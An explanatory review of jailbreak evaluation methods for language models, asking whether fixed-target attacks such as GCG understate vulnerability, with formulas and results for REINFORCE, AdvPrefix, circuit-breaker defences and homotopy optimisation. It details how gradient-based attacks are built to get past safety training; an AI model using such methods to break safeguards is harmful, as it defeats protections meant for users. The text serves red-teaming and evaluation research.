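# Do fixed-target red-teaming methods systematically understate model vulnerability?

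## What attack-based safety tests measure

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to learn where it fails. The term comes from Cold War military exercises in which "red" attackers played against "blue" defenders (*STAR*, 2024). A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), describes AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". For a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, this mostly means looking for prompts that draw out answers the developer has trained the model to withhold. People can do this by hand, but programs now do much of it. Researchers summarize the results as the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. A low share then serves as evidence of safety, sometimes inside a safety case, which *International AI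 Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

Many automated attacks are fixed-target methods, which search for a prompt that makes the model produce one text chosen in advance, typically the opening words of a compliant answer. If the search fails, the evaluator counts the model as robust on that request. Whether that is justified depends on what the test measures.

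### The parts of a test

A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around the restrictions on a model's output, which is roughly how the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In a prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into text that the model reads alongside its legitimate instructions. The attacker may be the user, overriding what the application's designer wrote, or an outsider who plants the instructions in a web page or an e-mail. NIST calls the second case indirect prompt injection, and its victim is often the user. The difference between jailbreaks and injections matters for measurement because a harmful answer to a jailbreak can take countless forms, while an injection is often meant to trigger one specific act, such as forwarding a private file.

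Attackers also differ in their access to the model. White-box attackers have the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Black-box attackers can only send prompts and read what comes back. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker also receives the model's scores for possible next words or only the finished text.

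The attacks an evaluator can run depend on their access to the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used fixed-target method from 2023, appends a suffix of about twenty tokens (words or fragments of words) to the request and replaces them one at a time, using gradients to help choose the replacements. It therefore needs white-box access to a model, but not necessarily the one being tested, because a suffix that works on one model may also work on another. PAIR, a black-box attack, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt based on each reply.

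Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the usual test formally. It starts from a list of harmful requests. An attack turns each request into one or more modified prompts, the attacked model answers them, and a judge (a person, a word filter or another model) marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack obtains a success. Despite the name it is a fraction of requests and not of attacks, a point Chouldechova and colleagues stress. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it, for $n$ requests $q_i$ with up to $K$ answers $y_{it}$ each, as

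$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right],$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate. The request list they reuse most is AdvBench, which has 520 entries.

The measured success rate depends heavily on $K$, the number of attempts per request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 90 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which this effect may explain much of the result. A method that varies the model's sampling settings had scored 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG, but it could choose from 392 answers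 per request, while GCG had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times each, with highly random sampling, the judge marked at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. A success rate therefore reflects both the attack and its search budget, meaning the gradient steps, sampled answers, judge calls and restarts it used.

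### The probability of a text

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens it has produced so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the probabilities at each step. In the notation of Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, slightly simplified,

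$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A three-token opening whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The same answer has a log-probability of about −139, which is easy to store. The logarithm rises whenever the probability rises, so the same prompt maximises both. The sum also gives each token its own term, which makes gradients simpler to compute. A fixed-target attack in the style of GCG searches for the prompt that maximises this sum for its chosen text.

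The product explains why attackers choose short texts. Nobody can write out beforehand the exact harmful answer a model would give, and even a correct guess would have a minute probability. A stock opening such as "Sure, here is", known as an affirmative target, is short enough to become likely. The evaluator, however, cares about the total probability of every answer that would count as harmful,

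$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\text{harmful}} P(y \mid x),$$

and the affirmative target is a stand-in for that sum.

### Three quantities and an inequality

Someone who asks how vulnerable a model is may have any of three quantities in mind.

The worst-case rate, $W$, is the share of requests for which at least one input in an allowed set makes the model fail. The evaluator has to state the set, for instance all suffixes of twenty tokens. No one can compute $W$ for that set by trying every suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ of them, more than the number of particles in the known universe. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison.

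The best-attacker rate, $B(c)$, is the share of requests on which the strongest attacker with search budget $c$ and a stated kind of access would obtain a harmful answer. The definition has to exclude an attacker who starts with the working prompt, since that attacker needs no search and $B(c)$ would equal $W$. Researchers disagree about how large $c$ should be. Nasr and colleagues want it very large, arguing that a defence should not pass as secure if a cluster of processors running for a day can break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that real attackers weigh costs, and they plot risk against computation used. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate.

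The test result, $T$, is what one particular attack achieved on one occasion. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes, the requests are the same throughout, and the attack kept to the allowed inputs and to budget $c$. Then

$$T \le B(c) \le W.$$

Every success in the test shows that an input that breaks the model exists and can be found within the limit $c$, but a failure does not rule one out. Che and colleagues likewise describe the worst behaviour found by any input-based test as a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible.

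The inequality is exact if both the model and the search are deterministic. If the model samples its answers, the definitions must also specify how likely a harmful answer has to be, or how many draws the attacker gets, and a single harmful answer no longer proves that a prompt works reliably. If the search is random, $B(c)$ is an average over runs, which a single run can exceed.

In a hypothetical example, a tester tries two attacks, A and B, on ten requests, with a budget $c$ large enough to run both.

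| Request | Some allowed input works | Best attacker within budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no |
| 9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |
| Rate | 90% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

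An evaluator who runs only attack A reports 30%. Running both attacks, and counting a request as broken if either one breaks it, gives 60%. That figure includes request 1, which only the weaker attack breaks. The evaluator never sees the columns for the best attacker and for the allowed inputs. Requests 7 and 10 therefore have the same record of two failed attacks, although a better attacker would have broken request 7 and no allowed input could break request 10.

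Real results vary at least as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 200 requests from the HarmBench list and at most ten steps per attack. GCG succeeded on 36% of the requests, a set of ready-made prompt templates on 86%, and PAIR on 98%. On a version of the model with additional safety training, GCG's success rate rose to 67%, while PAIR's fell to 75%. An evaluator using only GCG would conclude that the safety training had made the model easier to attack, while one using only PAIR would conclude the reverse. Each success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, and because the true level could be higher by an unknown amount, these rates cannot show which model is more vulnerable.

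### "Understate" and "systematically"

A test understates vulnerability if its result is below the best-attacker rate or the worst-case rate, and any claim of understatement should specify which. In the example, attack A understates the best-attacker rate by 40 percentage points and the worst-case rate by 60. Nobody knows the exact gaps for a real model, but the difference between a test's result and a stronger attack's result is a lower bound on both. On Qwen3-4B, the GCG test understates the best-attacker rate by at least 62 points, provided the budget is large enough for the PAIR run and the judge was right about PAIR's successes.

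An understatement is systematic if it keeps the same direction across models and does not vanish with more runs of the same method. With a perfect judge, the condition about direction is met almost automatically, because no test can give a result above $W$. The claim is therefore substantive only if the gap is non-negligible on many different models and persists when the tests are repeated.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate sampling variation, which shrinks as the data grow, from bias, which remains. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, shows that for tasks with a fixed set of possible verdicts, the attack success rate converges on the true vulnerability only to the family of attacks in the test. A longer list of requests makes the estimate for those attacks more precise but does not measure vulnerability to others.

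The 62-point gap on Qwen3-4B may not be systematic in this sense. GCG ran for ten steps there, whereas its usual setting, according to Nasr and colleagues, is 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step. A full-length run might close much of the gap. If it did, the shortfall would have come from the small search budget rather than the fixed target.

### What a test holds fixed

The word "fixed" invites confusion, because a test may hold several things constant and critics have objected to each of them.

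- The target text. GCG in its usual form rewards the same affirmative opening from the first step to the last. An adaptive-target method revises what it rewards in response to the model's answers.
- The list of requests. A shared list lets researchers compare results, but it can be a poor sample of real harms. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from one published list and found that answering them would clearly break the provider's policy in just one case.
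- The attacked model's parameters. Geisler and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, leave the parameters alone and change only the input. Che and colleagues alter the parameters or the internal activations as a test in its own right. A search can also pass through weakened versions of the model and return to the original for the final count.
- The attack procedure. Evaluators often replay a stored collection of old jailbreaks, or run a standard attack without adjusting it to the defence in front of them. An adaptive attack is one that somebody has designed or tuned against the particular defence. With such attacks Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

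The case against fixed-target methods chiefly concerns the target text and the attacked model's parameters. Evidence about the other two items, such as the twelve broken defences, is easily mistaken for support, since an adaptive attack can keep the same target throughout. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, they tuned their attack by reinforcement learning, but success still meant making the model print a phrase chosen beforehand. In that setting, printing the phrase is the failure itself rather than a stand-in for it, so keeping the phrase fixed does not weaken the evaluation.

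### Four faults

Four faults, alone or together, can cause a test to report that an attack failed even though a harmful input exists within the allowed set.

An attack's objective may reward something other than harm. The search can then score well and still end with a harmless answer, or discard a prompt whose harmful answer opens with words other than the target. Geisler and colleagues call an objective inconsistent when a better score does not always mean a stronger attack. They observe that even an all-powerful optimiser might fail to find a successful attack with such an objective, so a larger budget does not fix the problem.

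A search that moves by small improvements can fail even when its objective is sound, because no small change from its starting point improves the score. For example, if the objective gives every refusal a zero and the model refuses everything, all nearby prompts score the same and the search has no direction to follow. Starting somewhere else may help, as may first solving an easier version of the problem whose solution is close to a solution of the hard one.

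A test can also miss a vulnerability because it stops searching before it finds an attack that would have worked. NIST describes this problem when it warns that current evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

A faulty judge can mislabel failed attacks as successes or successful ones as failures, so the measured success rate can be too high or too low.

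Evaluators cannot identify the fault from the success rate alone, but they can find clues in the record of the search. If the score was high but the model's answer was harmless, the search probably had the wrong goal. If the score was still improving when the budget ran out, there was too little search. A score that never moved suggests that the search had no path to follow, but this is the least certain reading, because a longer run might eventually have improved the score.

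## Fixed target texts and why they are a poor measure of harm

### The affirmative target and GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG together with an objective that most later optimisation-based attacks took over. The attacker chooses a text $a$ of $H$ tokens, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. For a request $q$ and a suffix $s$, the loss is the average negative log-probability of that text,

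$$L(s) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log P(a_t \mid q, s, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin its answer with $a$. Zou and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which makes no difference to the search because the length of $a$ is fixed.

Tokens are discrete, so an attack cannot move a suffix slightly in the direction of the gradient. GCG uses the gradient only to propose changes. At each step, it estimates how replacing the token at each position in the suffix would change the loss, and keeps the 256 most promising replacements per position. From these it draws 512 single-token changes at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best one for the next step. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs mainly in choosing one position before trying replacements. GCG made Llama 2 7B Chat output the exact harmful string for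 57% of the target strings, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would fit only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. The first token alone is too weak a target, because a prompt can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. An opening that repeats the request avoids both problems, and they expected that a model that had begun to comply would continue.

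Using a fixed target also limited the computation the search needed. A model can score every token of a known text in one pass, but it has to write a new answer token by token. Geisler and colleagues found that a full GCG step against Llama 3 8B, with all 512 candidates, takes about 1.3 seconds on a high-end processor, roughly as long as generating one 128-token answer. The loss on a fixed text also has a gradient, which a yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer lacks.

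In 2023 compliance often did follow the affirmative opening. Counting any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against Vicuna 7B and on 56 of 100 against Llama 2 7B Chat. A single suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2. GCG suffixes also appear to do more than force an opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports tests of more than a thousand of them on Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. In one test the experimenters wrote an affirmative opening into the model's answer themselves, so the suffix did not have to produce it. Many of the suffixes still raised the success rate more than a meaningless string did. A search for the affirmative target can therefore find prompts that weaken the model's refusals more generally, although the loss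 has no term for this.

### An improbable text and a harmless continuation

*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) describes the affirmative objective as overconstrained, because it requires the same wording from every model, and misspecified, because a model can produce that wording without doing any harm.

Small changes to the target's wording can affect an attack's success. Llama 3 tends to open its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues cut only "Sure" from the target and ran GCG again, the final losses fell and the success rate rose. The gap in probability between a stock text and a model's own phrasing can be large. *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that renews its target each round. In one of its examples, the fixed text had a log-probability of −52.63 and a text sampled from the model had one of −36.68, which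 makes the sampled text about eight million times as probable. Optimising the suffix for the fixed text raised that text's log-probability only to −39.07.

Because the loss is an average over the target's tokens, it can also hide a low probability on the first token, which often matters most. Suppose a target has twenty tokens. With one suffix, the model gives each of them a probability of 82%. With another, it gives the first token 3% and each of the rest 98%. The loss is about 0.2 in both cases, and the probability of the whole text is about 2%. But many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. The first suffix then produces the target every time, while the second never does, because some other token, quite possibly the start of an apology, is more probable than "Sure". *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports this pattern in a GCG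 run against Llama 2 7B. Low-loss suffixes succeeded more often than others, but some failed because the first token remained improbable, and many suffixes with higher losses worked. *Don't Say No* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) sampled fifty suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step run, and the suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate. GCG normally returns the suffix with the lowest loss, so it can discard a working attack it has already found.

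Misspecification is the more serious defect because a better search cannot fix it. Geisler and colleagues describe a case where GCG got Gemma 1.1 7B to assign the affirmative opening a probability of more than 60%, a very good result by the attack's own measure. The model then completed the answer harmlessly, in a tone they describe as almost mocking the attacker.

Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled 800 GCG attacks covering fifty requests and four models. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but the kind of failure varied. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 seldom refused and instead gave answers that stopped after the opening or drifted into something useless, such as sarcasm. Attacks with lower final losses met fewer refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful answers rose by nearly as much, and more than 80% of the attacks still failed. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the target directly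 into the model's answer (prefilling), which is equivalent to driving the loss to zero. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was still not much higher than GCG's.

They suspect that developers trained the newer models either to avoid stock openings or to recover after producing one. If so, the affirmative target became a worse measure of vulnerability partly because it was so widely used.

### Consistency

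The probability of a harmful answer to a prompt $x$ splits into two parts. Writing $A$ for the event that the answer begins with the target,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = P(A \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid A, x) + P(\text{not } A \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not } A, x).$$

A fixed-target attack ranks prompts by $P(A \mid x)$ and ignores the other factors. Suppose one prompt produces the opening 60% of the time, but harm follows in only 2% of those cases and never otherwise, so its overall chance of a harmful answer is 1.2%. A second prompt produces the opening only 1% of the time, and harm follows in half of those cases. Without the opening, it still gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, so its overall chance is about 40%. If these were the only allowed prompts, a perfect optimiser would return the first, and a weaker one could return the more harmful prompt by chance.

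Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) made this point about image classifiers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, after breaking thirteen published defences. They call an objective without this fault "consistent", and they treat consistency as separate from ease of optimisation and more fundamental.

One of the thirteen defences shows how an inconsistent objective can work against the attacker. It tries to detect manipulated images by adding random noise and measuring how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. The standard attack makes the wrong class's lead as large as it can. A larger lead can shrink more, so the harder the attack optimises, the easier its images are to detect. Tramèr and colleagues kept the optimiser but changed the objective, adjusting each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class.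 The detector's inventors had reported a detection rate of 71%, but it caught only 17% of these attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged their objective over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

### Rewarding harm instead of a text

Geisler and colleagues bring the same remedy to language models. Let $R(y)$ be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for an answer $y$ to the original request. The attack looks for the prompt that maximises the expected score over the model's own answers,

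$$J(x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

If the score is the probability that $y$ is harmful, then $J(x)$ equals $P(\text{harmful} \mid x)$, so the objective is consistent. Any harmful answer counts toward $J(x)$, regardless of how it begins.

No one can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible answers, but sampling can estimate its gradient. The judge sees the original request without the suffix, so $R(y)$ does not depend on the suffix, and only the probabilities change. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

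$$\nabla J(x) = \sum_{y} R(y)\,\nabla P(y \mid x) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model. An attacker can sample $K$ answers, have the judge score them, and average $R(y)\,\nabla \log P(y \mid x)$ without differentiating the judge. This is the REINFORCE policy-gradient estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning. REINFORCE usually adjusts a model's parameters, but here the attacker uses it to change the prompt and leaves the parameters fixed.

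With only a few samples the estimate is very noisy. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline from each score. Geisler and colleagues use the mean score of the other samples, known as a leave-one-out baseline:

$$\nabla J(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\right]\nabla \log P(y_i \mid x).$$

Subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate. The probabilities of the model's answers add up to one for every prompt, so $\nabla \log P(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over those answers. Multiplying it by a number that does not depend on $y_i$ leaves the average at zero, and the baseline for $y_i$ is such a number because it is computed without $y_i$.

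Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their weights are about +0.87, −0.20, −0.33 and −0.33, so the step makes the harmful answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four scores are equal, every weight is zero and the search has no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the baseline, so that when every answer is a refusal, the search at least makes those refusals less likely.

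This method reduces to the affirmative objective when the sampler always returns the affirmative target $a$, the score is always 1, and there is no baseline. The gradient is then $\nabla \log P(a \mid x)$, the same as GCG's. This is a biased estimate of $\nabla J$ because it treats the target as if the model always produced it, however improbable it is, and assigns it the full harm score regardless of what the model would write next.

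In practice, the attack departs from its derivation because a safety-trained model refuses almost every time at the start, so samples drawn only from the model would provide very little information. Geisler and colleagues instead use up to four answers per step: a starting text, which is normally the affirmative target with a guaranteed minimum score, one random sample, the greedy answer, and the most harmful answer found so far. They acknowledge that the loss is not strictly consistent from one step to the next, because the answers and their baselines keep changing.

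### What the new objective gained

Geisler and colleagues used their objective in two attacks, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD adjusts all its tokens at once as continuous mixtures, then rounds them to real tokens. The team ran both attacks on 200 HarmBench requests and used HarmBench's judge to score one greedily decoded answer per request.

| Attacked model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
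|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The success rate rose in all ten comparisons, and for GCG on Llama 3 8B it roughly doubled. Both attacks in each pair ran for the same number of steps, but a REINFORCE step in GCG takes about 2 to 11 times as long as an ordinary one, depending on the length of the answers. Geisler and colleagues also gave ordinary GCG 5,000 steps, ten times its usual number, and on Llama 3 the REINFORCE attacks still had higher success rates at most running times. In the GCG runs, the same judge guided the attack and scored the result, so the attack could have overfit to that judge. The PGD runs used a different judge for guidance, and the success rate rose there too.

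In further experiments on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues separated the objective's two roles in GCG, proposing token changes and choosing among them. Random proposals beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the REINFORCE objective was used to choose the best. Proposals from the affirmative gradient also worked well with the same selection method. The optimiser could evidently reach harmful prompts already, but selection by the affirmative score missed them.

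Adding a randomly sampled answer to the affirmative target did not raise the success rate, which stayed at about 35%. The rate rose to 56% when the attack also kept the most harmful answer found so far, and to 73% when it also included the greedy answer. In one run that Geisler and colleagues traced, a random answer became harmful at step 7 and the greedy answer at step 17. The affirmative target became more probable at first, then less probable once the greedy answer was harmful.

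The most quoted result concerns circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Against Llama 3 8B with this defence, GCG with the affirmative target succeeded on 2% of requests and the REINFORCE attack on 50%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because for the 50% Geisler and colleagues replaced the affirmative starting text with harmful answers already obtained from the undefended Llama 3, and counted only requests on which that earlier attack had succeeded. When REINFORCE started from the affirmative target, it succeeded on 23%. They also note that the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, which makes some of the successes less useful to an attacker.

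### Better texts, still fixed

AdvPrefix, the method of Zhu and colleagues, keeps the fixed-target search but chooses the target text more carefully. Uncensored models, which other developers have trained not to refuse, write many possible openings for each request, steered towards the attacked model's own style. A program then scores each opening on how often the attacked model goes on to give a harmful answer when the opening is prefilled, which addresses misspecification, and on how probable the opening is before any optimisation, which addresses the rigid wording. These criteria often conflict, because longer openings tend to lead to harm more reliably but are less probable, so the program ranks openings by a weighted sum. The attack targets the best opening, or the combined probability of the best four. AdvPrefix adapts this target to the model only before the search begins and keeps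 it fixed from then on.

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG for 1,000 steps on fifty requests, four times each, with a single target per request and suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens.

| Attacked model | Standard target, 20 tokens | Standard target, 40 tokens | AdvPrefix, 20 tokens | AdvPrefix, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 54.6% | 69.7% |
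| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 9.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |

A longer suffix gives the optimiser more freedom and generally lowers the loss. On Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, it doubled the success rate of the standard target. On the three newer models it made little difference to the standard target, while AdvPrefix gained 8 to 15 points. This is what we would expect from an inconsistent objective, where a lower loss does not reliably make the attack more successful. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GCG to generate the entire prompt instead of a suffix. With the standard target, Llama 3's outright refusals fell from 46% with the short suffix to 16%, yet the success rate stayed at about 14%. AdvPrefix reached 80% in this setting, which is the source of the paper's headline gain "from 14% to 80%". The same judge selected the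 openings and scored the answers, which could have favoured AdvPrefix, but Zhu and colleagues report similar relative gains with three other judges.

Geisler and colleagues tested AdvPrefix alongside their own objective, so we can separate the effect of which target text is used from the effect of keeping it fixed.

| Objective and text | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
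| Standard affirmative target, fixed | 35% | 2% |
| AdvPrefix target, fixed | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE, starting from the standard target | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE, starting from the AdvPrefix target | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a well-chosen fixed text raises the success rate almost as much as the adaptive objective does. Most of the standard test's shortfall there came from the particular sentence it used, and an evaluator could have avoided that part by choosing a better fixed sentence. Against circuit breakers, the better text alone achieves only a 14% success rate, and the REINFORCE objective more than triples that rate when it starts from the same text.

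### Refusal and harmfulness

The REINFORCE objective is sounder in theory than the affirmative objective and scores better, but its advantage may come largely from suppressing refusals rather than from steering the model towards more harmful content. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) saved every intermediate prompt from several attacks, sampled many answers to each and scored them for harm. The scores tended to form clusters, roughly refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful ones. As GCG ran, refusals became rarer, but the other answers became no more harmful on average. Beyer and colleagues had expected this of the affirmative objective, which does not reward harm once the model complies. They also saw very similar curves for REINFORCE-GCG, and they say the reason is unclear.

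Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective with no target text, which makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible. The idea is that a model that usually opens with a refusal will then open in many other ways. After 250 GCG steps, with fifty sampled answers per request, this objective reached 84% on Llama 3.1 8B, against 79% for the affirmative target. Results were also close on a version of Llama 2 trained to recover from affirmative openings (55% against 52%). The affirmative target did better on Gemma 3 1B (87% against 79%) and on a model with circuit breakers (11% against 7%). After only five steps on Llama 3.1, the objective without a target text had reached 64%. The affirmative target had reached 46%, which was no better than sampling fifty answers to the unmodified request.

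With only one answer per request, the affirmative target did better on all four models after 250 steps, by 37% to 29% on Llama 3.1. A fixed target text seems to help most when the attacker has a single try and needs the model to comply reliably. It added little in these tests when the aim was to find out whether a model will ever give a harmful answer.

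## Continuation and homotopy methods in optimization

Replacing a fixed target text with a judge's score gives a search the right goal, but the search can still get stuck. GCG and similar attacks stall at a local minimum, a prompt that no small change improves, even if a far better prompt exists. Continuation methods are a general remedy that solves an easy version of the problem first, then turns it step by step into the hard one, starting each new search from the previous solution.

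Allgower and Georg (1990), in the introduction to *Numerical Continuation Methods*, trace continuation to Poincaré's work in the 1880s, and its use for solving systems of nonlinear equations to Lahaye in 1934. The NEOS Guide's online page *Homotopy Methods* says continuation is usually slower than ordinary methods but useful when those get trapped.

### Following a path

Let $f$ be the function to minimise and $g$ a function whose minimum is easy to find. A homotopy is a continuous family of functions $H(x,t)$ with $H(x,0) = g(x)$ and $H(x,1) = f(x)$. The simplest is a blend,

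$$H(x,t) = (1-t)\,g(x) + t\,f(x).$$

Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005), in *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Find a minimum of $g$, which is the solution at $t = 0$.
2. Increase $t$ by a small step.
3. Run an ordinary local search on the new function, starting from the last solution.
4. Repeat until $t = 1$.

Many methods also predict where the solution will go before they correct it. Allgower and Georg (1993) survey these predictor-corrector methods. The prediction comes from the fact that the slope $H_x$ is zero at every minimum. Differentiating $H_x(x(t),t) = 0$ with respect to $t$ gives

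$$x'(t) = -H_{xx}^{-1}\,H_{xt}.$$

With several variables, $H_{xx}$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and the formula works only if that matrix is nonsingular (has an inverse). The implicit function theorem relies on the same condition. Keller proves a general form of the theorem in *Lectures on Numerical Methods in Bifurcation Problems* (1986). Suppose $H_x = 0$ at some point $(x_0, t_0)$, $H_{xx}$ is nonsingular there, and $H_x$ and $H_{xx}$ are continuous nearby. Then for every $t$ close enough to $t_0$ there is exactly one stationary point near $x_0$, and it moves continuously with $t$.

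The theorem covers only a neighbourhood, so its condition must hold again at each new point. Keller also derives how large a step the theorem allows. When $H_{xx}$ is close to singular, this step is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the norm of $H_{xx}^{-1}$, so in one dimension, halving the curvature cuts the step to about a quarter.

### A worked example

The function $f(x) = x^4 - 4x^2 + x$ has two minima, a better one at $x \approx -1.473$, where $f \approx -5.44$, and a poorer one at $x \approx 1.347$, where $f \approx -2.62$. A local maximum at $x \approx 0.126$ separates them. At $x = 1$ the slope is −3, so a descent from there moves right and stops at the poorer minimum.

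We now blend $f$ with $g(x) = x^2 + x$, whose only minimum is at −0.5. The second column below shows how that minimum moves as $t$ grows. The third column shows the same for $g(x) = x^2 - x$, whose minimum is at 0.5.

| $t$ | Solution, starting from $x^2 + x$ | Solution, starting from $x^2 - x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | −1.165 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | −1.366 | 1.225 |
| 0.75 | −1.437 | 1.306 |
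| 1 | −1.473 | 1.347 |
| Final value of $f$ | −5.44 | −2.62 |

In the second column, the path has initial slope $x'(0) = -2.25$. A predictor therefore gives an estimate of −1.06 at $t = 0.25$, which the local search corrects to −1.165.

We can check that this path never breaks. The slope of the blend is $H_x = 4tx^3 + 2(1-5t)x + 1$. At $x = 0$ it equals 1 for every $t$, so a stationary point can never cross zero and the path stays negative. Wherever $H_x = 0$, the second derivative works out as

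$$H_{xx} = 8tx^2 - \frac{1}{x},$$

which is positive for every negative $x$. The condition of the implicit function theorem therefore holds all the way.

The path from $x^2 - x$ is just as smooth, but it ends in the wrong minimum. At $t = 0.5$ that blend is symmetric and its two minima are equally deep. After that, the search follows the shallower one. The calculation doesn't reveal the error, because the slope is zero and the curvature is positive at every step.

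Even on the successful path, solving $g$ helped only by supplying a good starting point. The intermediate problems added nothing, because ordinary descent on $f$ from −0.5, or from any other point to the left of the hill, also reaches the global minimum.

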